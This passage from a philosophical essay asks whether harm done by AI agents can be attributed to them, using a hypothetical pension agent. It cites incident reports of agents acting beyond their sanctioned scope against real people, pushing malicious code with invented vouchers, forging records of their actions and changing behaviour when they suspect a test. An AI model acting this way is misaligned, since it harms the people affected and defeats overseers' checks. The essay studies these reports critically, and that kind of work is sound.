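The second incident happened at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran seven models on a hacking challenge 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

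Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this may not be the rate of any one model. The last column below gives the range of underlying rates that would fit each result reasonably well if the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
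| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The pooled figure is too low for Mythos 5 and probably too high for most of the others. It mainly reflects how many runs AISI gave each model.

A tendency can be a disposition even if it shows in only a fifth of runs. We would call a glass fairly fragile if it broke in one fall out of five. It matters more whether something distinguishes the runs in which the model goes out of bounds. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. Suppose this had happened in 12 of Mythos 5's runs, including 8 of the 9 in which it went out of bounds. The model would then have gone out of bounds in 67% of the runs where it thought it was stuck and 3% of the rest, which would be a much more definite disposition than a 21% chance in every run. AISI says that the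 mistake isn't the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds with correct instructions.

The nine runs may also not reflect nine independent choices. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals show.

Observers also disagree about what the agents were disposed to do. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, thinks that they found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them. AISI accepts that it hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people. But when someone publicly challenged one agent's code, that agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is hard to explain if it saw nothing wrong with that activity. The loophole reading fits the Hugging Face agents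 even less well, since their instructions specified which weakness to use.

An agent that consistently follows the literal words of its instructions and ignores what the person obviously wanted still has a settled way of weighing reasons. If Mythos 5 did this across many kinds of task, the resulting harm could be attributable to it, much as a stopped pension is attributable to a clerk who applies every rule to the letter.

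AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Such filters can hide a model's tendency without removing it, so good behaviour by the public version wouldn't show that the underlying model lacks it.

### Low rates and many runs

A small chance of harm in each run can make harm almost certain over many. If the chance per run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful run in *n* is

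1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each run has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful run in 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The average number of harmful runs is three.

A single known harm is weak evidence about an agent if someone searched many decisions to find it. Suppose a careful pension agent wrongly stops 1% of payments and a reckless one wrongly stops 20%. Over 300 files, the careful agent has a 95% chance of at least one wrongful stop, and the reckless agent is practically certain to have one, so learning that one occurred hardly helps to tell them apart. Finding a wrongful stop in a single file picked at random is stronger evidence, because it is 20 times as likely with the reckless agent. News reports usually provide the weaker kind of evidence, because someone has already searched many decisions for a bad one.

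The calculation changes if the runs aren't independent. If the 300 files come in three batches of 100, and any error affects a whole batch, the chance of any harm falls to about 3%, but each error makes 100 pensioners lose their payments at once. Agents that read each other's messages are more like these batches than like 300 independent runs.

The office could have foreseen from the 1% figure that somebody would lose a payment, but the figure doesn't explain why this woman lost hers. Every file might have the same 1% chance of a stopped payment, which would make it random who lost one. Or the agent might stop the payment almost every time on three of the files and never on the other 297. The average is the same, but in the second case the woman's payment stopped because of how the agent treats files like hers. The investigator can find out which is true by running the woman's file another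 100 times, expecting about one stop in the first case and nearly 100 in the second.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

Predicting how an agent will behave in ordinary use from how it behaves in tests assumes that it behaves the same way in both. The Hugging Face agents give some reason to doubt this, because they adjusted their behavior to what they thought a checker would examine. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain small, successful forgeries. However, they showed no such interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a checker could also have read. Mehta's results give the assumption some support, because telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference to what the models reported.

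AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agents in its runs thought they were in a fictional scenario. According to its technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

An agent might behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose the pension agent wrongly stops 5% of payments when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 80% of laboratory runs but only 5% of live ones. The error rate will be 8% in the laboratory and about 19% in live use. But an agent might also be less careful in a test, because it thinks that nobody can get hurt. If it wrongly stops 20% of payments when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't, the rate will be 17% in the laboratory and about 6% in live use. An investigator who doesn't know whether suspecting a test makes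 the agent more or less careful can't correct for the difference.

The two kinds of agent also differ in how responsible they are. An agent that attacks people it believes to be fictional is like an actor who fires a gun he thinks is a prop. He may have an excuse, unless he should have checked. An agent that is careful only in tests is more like an officer who is kind to callers only when her supervisor is listening. She can't claim to be unable to recognise hardship or act on it, so her harshness at other times seems more attributable to her. But she may be kind because of the supervisor and not the callers, like the man who kept his sexist joke to himself.

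The pension office could look for such a difference by replaying exact copies of live files, with no sign of a test, and comparing the results with the original decisions. If the rates matched, the investigator could be more confident in experiments based on those files, but she would still know little about what the agent would do in a situation as strange as the one the Hugging Face agents faced.

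## When attribution to the system fails, and who is left responsible

Even if the pension agent's record shows that it regularly lets a weak suspicion outweigh grave hardship, the agent may not be responsible for the woman's missed medicine. Something other than this pattern may have caused her payments to stop, whoever trained the agent may be responsible for the pattern, or the agent may not be the kind of thing that can be blamed.

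### Excuses and exemptions

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, hold that an agent is to blame for a wrong only if it is a moral agent, caused the wrong, and knew or should have known what it was doing. They list three kinds of fact that can defeat blame. A *justification* shows that the act wasn't wrong, as when a man breaks a promise to help a friend move because his mother needs urgent care. An *excuse* is something about the situation, such as dizziness, coercion or ignorance that isn't the agent's fault. An *exemption* applies to an agent that can't respond to moral reasons well enough for blame to make sense, such as a small child.

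If the software garbled the note about the medicine, the pension agent has an excuse for this stop only. If the agent can't treat anyone's hardship as a reason, it is exempt from responsibility, even on files where it happens to do the right thing. An investigator might establish the excuse from the text the agent read that day, but she would need many files to establish the exemption.

Even if an agent is not to blame for an act, the act may still express the agent's way of judging. JoJo may be exempt from blame because of his upbringing, but his cruelty is plainly his own. So an act may be attributable to an agent who cannot be held accountable for it.

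### Choices that turned on wording or chance

Suppose the agent stops the woman's payment in 97 of 100 runs when the clerk's note says that she "relies on" her pension for medicine, but in only 4 of 100 when it says that she "needs" it. Libert and colleagues found swings about this large in some of the models they tested. The woman then lost her pension because of the verb in the clerk's note. How the agent weighs hardship doesn't explain the stop, so the stop doesn't express how the agent weighs hardship.

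Letting a verb determine such a decision doesn't necessarily show contempt for the woman, because the agent probably doesn't know that the verb has this effect. We would certainly blame a judge who decided cases by tossing a coin, but he knows that he is tossing it and could decide properly if he took the trouble.

The reply is stronger if the agent can tell when it is unsure and proceeds anyway. An investigator could check whether the agent makes a phone call, or refers the file to an officer, more often on files where its verdicts vary most. If it takes these steps when unsure about files that put the office's money at risk, but not about those that put a pensioner's health at risk, it seems to care too little about the pensioner.

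Instability also excuses only the decisions it affects. If the agent wavers only on evenly balanced files, its harsh decisions on clearer files may still express a settled way of weighing hardship.

### An agent that only wants approval

In another version of the case, the agent gives weight to hardship only when its instructions mention that inspectors read the files, so it stops once the office deletes that line. This agent would fit Semler's claim that training on ratings teaches models to seek approval. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, it is exempt from responsibility if it can't recognise moral reasons at all.

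But wanting approval doesn't excuse the officer who is kind to callers only when her supervisor is listening, because she could respond to their hardship if she cared to. The agent resembles her if it sometimes responds to hardship even when it has no approval to gain. If it never does, it may resemble the psychopath, whom Levy and Wallace would exempt from responsibility but Scanlon and Talbert would not.

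Veluwenkamp and Hindriks favour exemption for an organisation that responds to prudential reasons but not to moral ones. They argue that our feeling that somebody must be to blame for what it did, however strong, can't justify treating it as a moral agent. This seems right, at least about accountability, because the pensioner's anger isn't evidence of what the agent can recognise.

### Patterns that somebody else installed

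Even a stable way of weighing moral reasons may not be the agent's own. Philosophers have explored this worry through stories about manipulated people, and Gudmunsen (2023) applies these stories to machines in *Artificial Moral Agency*.

In one of Alfred Mele's stories, Ann is a philosopher who works hard because she enjoys it. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life, so their dean hires scientists to rework Beth's values to match Ann's. The change surprises Beth, but she fully endorses her new life. Many people think Ann is responsible for how she lives and Beth isn't, although their minds now work alike. This view is the *soft-line* reply. On the *hard-line* reply, which Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson defend, Beth's history doesn't matter, and she is as responsible as Ann.

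In other stories, the interference happens at the start of a life. Mele imagines a being called Diana, who assembles a human zygote in a particular way because she can work out what the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do thirty years later. Ernie does it after careful, rational deliberation. In a story by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, and he eventually decides to kill someone, as they intended. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible, whether the programming happened a few seconds before the act or forty years before.

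Fischer thinks that agents like Beth aren't responsible, but that Ernie and Plum are. The scientists overrode values that Beth already had. Ernie and Plum had no earlier values to override, so the way they reason is their own.

This distinction helps with the pension agent, because people can interfere with it at different times. Suppose a fraudster hid a line in a letter to the office, telling the agent to suspend the woman's account. The investigator can delete the line and rerun the file 100 times. If the agent now telephones in 95 of those runs, the fraudster's line probably caused the suspension, and the agent has an excuse similar to that of someone under hypnosis. But if the agent obeys instructions in many letters, it is gullible, as a clerk who did the same would be. The suspension is then attributable to its gullibility, though not to indifference to hardship.

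Now suppose there was no fraudster, and the office instead retrained a considerate agent in March to cut losses. The agent resembles Beth, and Fischer would probably say its new pattern isn't its own. However, this assumes the same agent existed before and after the retraining. If retraining replaced one agent with another, the new one is more like Plum, who never had any other values.

Ordinarily, nobody attacks or retrains the agent, and it has the dispositions that its developer's training gave it. Gudmunsen argues that such an agent isn't responsible either, because an agent can't be responsible for an act if another agent's action is the *causal source* of that act. The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias define a causal source as, roughly, the factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to the result. When a woman travels home, the source is usually her own decision,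 because in many different circumstances she would have stayed away if she had decided to. But if scientists had given her an unshakable wish to go home, the source would be their action.

Gudmunsen argues that this condition doesn't excuse everyone, even though parents and teachers influence us all, because other people cause only some of what an ordinary person does, such as certain habits and tastes. The person's own reasoning, genes and luck account for much of the rest. A child whom a cult indoctrinates from birth, however, may not be responsible for many of her actions. Designed systems are similar, because usually nothing competes with the designer's influence. Gudmunsen applies this conclusion to every existing system built with ordinary machine learning.

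The condition gives odd results when nobody caused the change. If a freak electrical field gave Ann's values to Beth, Gudmunsen would count Beth as autonomous, although she had no more say in the change than when the scientists made it. Fischer also finds it unclear why another agent's involvement should matter if that agent didn't intend the change.

It is also doubtful that developers are the causal source of most of what a language model does. Its character comes partly from text that millions of people wrote for other purposes, and training on a narrow task can produce emergent misalignment that nobody planned. Gudmunsen's argument doesn't require the designer to intend the result, so the fact that developers are often surprised doesn't refute it. But a developer could measure how much its own choices matter by retraining the model with ten different recipes. If nine of the ten agents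 are harsh to pensioners, the harshness probably comes from something the recipes share, such as the text, much as a person's temper may come from her genes. If only the three recipes that reward low fraud losses produce harsh agents, the developer's choice is a much more likely cause.

I doubt that upbringing and training differ in kind. Parents do have less control than developers, and a child can argue with them and later drop what they taught her, which is a good reason to blame a grown child more readily than a model. But the model's harshness may still be its own. Plum is selfish, whoever made him so, and anyone deciding whether to trust him should take that into account.

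### Which thing the pattern belongs to

"The agent" has so far meant whatever stopped the payment, but several things could fit that description, including the weights and the hardware. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers denies that we are talking to an abstract model when we use a chatbot. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he objects that a model doesn't change over a conversation and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one character. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because servers in New York, Texas and California can handle successive parts of one conversation, and a single server can handle many conversations at once.

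This leaves the *running instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Chalmers prefers the thread of the conversation, because some services switch models partway through. If the office's software switched to a cheaper model between reading the woman's file and stopping her payment, there would be two instances but only one thread.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these because he thinks little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also reuses its earlier internal computations. To predict what follows the 101st token, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 streams of information from earlier positions (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 positions). Beckmann and Butlin think this reuse favours the running instance, as well as the persona views.

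For the pension office, the choice affects what happens when someone copies or updates the system.

| Candidate | If the office makes a copy | If the developer updates the model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every copy is the same bearer, even in other offices | Strictly a new bearer | Behaves differently under different instructions |
| Running instance | Each conversation is a separate bearer | Only later conversations are affected | Ends with the conversation |
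| Persona across conversations | Copies share it if they show the same character | It survives if the character does | May not explain everything the system does |
| Deployment configuration | Identical set-ups share a pattern of conduct | A new configuration | Includes the office's own instructions |

When a human officer stops a payment, the same person has the settled way of judging, makes the decision and is there afterwards to apologise. None of these candidates does all three as well. The instance stopped the payment but no longer exists, while the configuration has a pattern across thousands of files but handled this one only through the instance.

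This would rule out attribution only if a single thing had to play every part, and we already divide these parts in organisations. A bank has a lending policy, for example, and a clerk refuses the loan. For attributability, it seems enough that the instance acted on a pattern that the configuration gives all its instances. The investigator should still choose her candidate before she tests it. Otherwise, when either the weights or the instructions look bad, a defender of the system can blame the other.

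Suppose the developer replaces the model a week later, and the new agent handles hardship cases well. Its good conduct doesn't clear the old agent. If the new agent apologised to the woman, it would be like an official apologising for his predecessor. To find out whether the stop came from a settled pattern, the investigator would need to run the old version.

### Blame that has no effect

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that nothing can be a proper target of praise or punishment unless others' reactions can affect it, physically or mentally. It considers present AI systems incapable of being affected, so holding them responsible would be absurd. It leaves open whether future systems could be, because if a scientist replaced your neurons one by one with chips that did the same work, it isn't obvious that you would stop feeling pain.

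If the woman blames the agent, it may feel nothing, and a new instance will probably treat the next pensioner just as harshly. This is a strong objection to holding the agent accountable, but it doesn't apply in the same way to attributability, because an act can express someone's judgment even if blame can no longer affect him. For example, a man who commits a murder and dies that night has still shown what he thought of his victim's life.

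An attributionist would have a problem if no argument could ever move the agent to treat hardship differently, because its harshness might then be more like hunger than like one of Scanlon's judgment-sensitive attitudes. The investigator could test this by telling the agent, in the same conversation, that most people with a new telephone log in from an unfamiliar device, and seeing whether it restores the payment. An agent that does so would pass even if it forgot the argument by morning. Forgetting affects whether we can hold the agent to account, but a failure to listen would also count against attributing the harshness to it.

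### An order for the investigation

These conditions suggest a procedure. Some questions are pointless until the investigator has answered others, so the order matters.

1. **Check that the act was wrong and caused the harm.** She needs the file as the agent received it, the options it had, and evidence that the woman missed her medicine because of the stop. If the stop was justified, there is no wrong to attribute.
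2. **Fix the candidate.** She records the exact deployment configuration, including the model version, and decides whether she is testing the weights, the persona or the whole configuration.
3. **Look for an excuse in this run.** She needs the exact input and the actions that followed. She looks for missing text, planted instructions and rules that left no choice, then repeats the run without them.
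4. **Test for stability.** She rewrites the woman's file in many ways without changing its facts, and runs each version many times.
5. **Test for reasons.** She changes the hardship and the evidence of fraud separately, includes files where approval and hardship conflict, and checks the resulting pattern on new files.
6. **Trace the pattern's origin.** She compares the agent with the same model under other instructions and with versions from before any retraining. Training records would help, and the developer may have to provide them.
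7. **Decide what kind of responsibility remains.** Attributability needs a pattern that explains this act and belongs to the candidate. Answerability also needs reasons that the agent can properly be asked to defend, and she should check any it states against its conduct. Accountability needs evidence that blame or sanctions could affect it, as well as a case that blaming it would be fair.

If the agent has an excuse at step 3, it isn't responsible for this stop, but the office may still want to run the later tests before letting it handle more files. An agent that fails steps 4 and 5 on nearly every subject may be exempt from responsibility. If it fails them only on hardship, it may still be responsible for other things, such as lying to a customer.

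If the office deleted the input, the investigator can't tell whether the note reached the agent, so attribution stays unproven. The missing evidence doesn't excuse the office, which has to explain why it let an agent stop people's pensions without keeping a record.

### Responsibility gaps

If harm cannot be attributed to the AI system, there may seem to be nobody left to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* presents them as arguing that people are responsible for a process only if they can control it once it has started. On this view, nobody is responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous system does, because nobody can control its decisions and punishing the system makes no sense.

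The chapter responds with the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, we would hold an army officer responsible for sending a child soldier into a fight in which the child kills civilians. The pension office is in much the same position if it knew, or should have known, that its agent would sometimes stop the wrong payments.

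The office needn't have foreseen the exact mistake to be responsible. The driver couldn't have predicted when he would have a seizure, and the office couldn't have predicted that a verb would make the difference, but both could have foreseen the kind of harm. The chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when even the kind of harm is unforeseeable. This might happen if, say, an agent that could only read files found an unknown flaw in the office's software and used it to stop payments.

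Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and that there can't be a reason to do something impossible. They conclude that it must be possible to attribute the blame, so there is no gap.

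As stated, this argument doesn't quite work, because blame could be fitting but fall on the artificial agent rather than on any human. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recognise elsewhere that blaming the agent would close the gap if it were a moral agent. So the argument also needs the premise that the agent can't be blamed.

Their explanation of why people believe in gaps is more persuasive. Sometimes a bad outcome is an accident and no one is to blame. We may think otherwise because we compare the machine to a human officer who would have stopped the payment, when a small child would be a better comparison. In other cases, someone is to blame indirectly. A person who sabotages a car can be to blame for the crash even though someone else was driving. Designers, manufacturers and regulators, whom they call *enablers*, can likewise be to blame for what a machine does.

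### Many people who owe an answer

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks that there are usually too many responsible people. He proposes that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and some acknowledgement of his part in it.

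Many people may be in this position after an accident with an AI system. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software speeds up a car when it mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car skids because its owner, Dan, has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and Kiener thinks both Carol and Dan must answer for it. In the pension case, the developer's engineers, the manager who set the target for fraud losses and the official who let the agent suspend payments unsupervised could all owe the woman an answer.

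Shoemaker disagrees about the lorry driver, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment. He and Kiener disagree partly about what counts as an answer. Kiener accepts one as simple as "I did my best, but I failed", whereas the woman probably wants to know why anybody thought a new telephone mattered more than her medicine. If twenty people each owed her a short acknowledgement, she might still not get that explanation from any of them. But on Kiener's view, the office couldn't justifiably tell her that the computer did it and there is nobody to talk to.

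### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that looking for missing blame distracts from a more practical problem, the *control gap*. An agent has a control gap if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. The definition includes emulation because a system that can't respond to moral reasons should at least act as if it could when people's welfare depends on it. If the pension agent can stop a payment in a second but can't reliably tell grave hardship from mild, it has a control gap, whether or not it is a moral agent.

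They think control gaps are wrong because these gaps expose others to unacceptable risk, as a drunk driver does even if he gets home without hitting anyone. An artificial agent's enablers therefore have a duty to close its gaps. They could make it a moral agent, put it under meaningful human control, engineer it to be safer, or rely on social control. The pension office could require an officer's approval before the agent stops anyone's only income, or let it delay a payment for an hour while someone telephones.

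Deciding how much risk is acceptable is difficult. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if an accident is blameless, the risk was acceptable. That doesn't help an office that wants to know whether it is to blame. The office could aim to make no more mistakes than careful human officers do, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks warn that the right standard may be stricter for machines, since we forgive people for some weaknesses that a machine needn't have.

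### How people divide the blame

Ordinary people don't necessarily divide responsibility as these theories recommend. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about a case in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts after dealing with a user. Participants rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100, and the study varied how much the user had told the system to do.

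| What the user told the AI to do | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Neither; the AI chose the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The second row is closest to the case of the pension office, which told its agent to keep fraud losses down and let it choose the method. In that row, people blamed the AI more than the user, and it made almost no difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal.

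In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. Participants rated a person who hacked the accounts after an AI told him only to make money at about 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI in his place. The difference was larger when the instruction was explicitly to hack: a person who obeyed was rated about 87, and an AI 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less able to refuse.

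Adding another party to the story tended to lower participants' ratings of the user. When the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In a version where the user asked only for money, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating was then 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single system. The user gave the same instruction in both cases, and nobody had told participants to divide a fixed total among the parties.

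These ratings are of one invented crime, so they may not predict how people would judge a pension office. They also don't show who is responsible. But they suggest that an office could be blamed less if it gave vaguer instructions or described its software as several agents.

### Whether blaming the system lets people off

On Kiener's view, which follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, assigning more responsibility to the pension agent wouldn't by itself leave the office with less. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death. Kiener also endorses Alex Kaiserman's principle that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about the person, the outcome and the relation between them, so it doesn't depend on whether somebody else is also responsible.

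The agent's part in the harm can still affect how much the office is to blame. Suppose the office had told the agent to telephone before any suspension, tested it on thousands of files, and found that it always obeyed. If the agent then stopped the woman's payment without calling, the office would be less to blame than if it had never tested the agent. But that would be because the office had taken care, and it would have the same defence if the agent were a mindless program.

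*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a soldier who orders a drone to fire after a defect makes it identify the wrong man. Most people would probably hold him less responsible than if he had shot the wrong man with a pistol. The chapter notes that he based his decision on false information from the drone. This can reduce his blame without making the drone responsible for anything.

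Tracing a harm to a settled pattern in the agent may even make the office more responsible, because a settled pattern is easier to find in testing. The office might reasonably have missed the problem if the agent stops payments once in 10,000 files for no discernible reason, but an afternoon of testing would have revealed it if the agent does so on 90 of every 100 files like the woman's.
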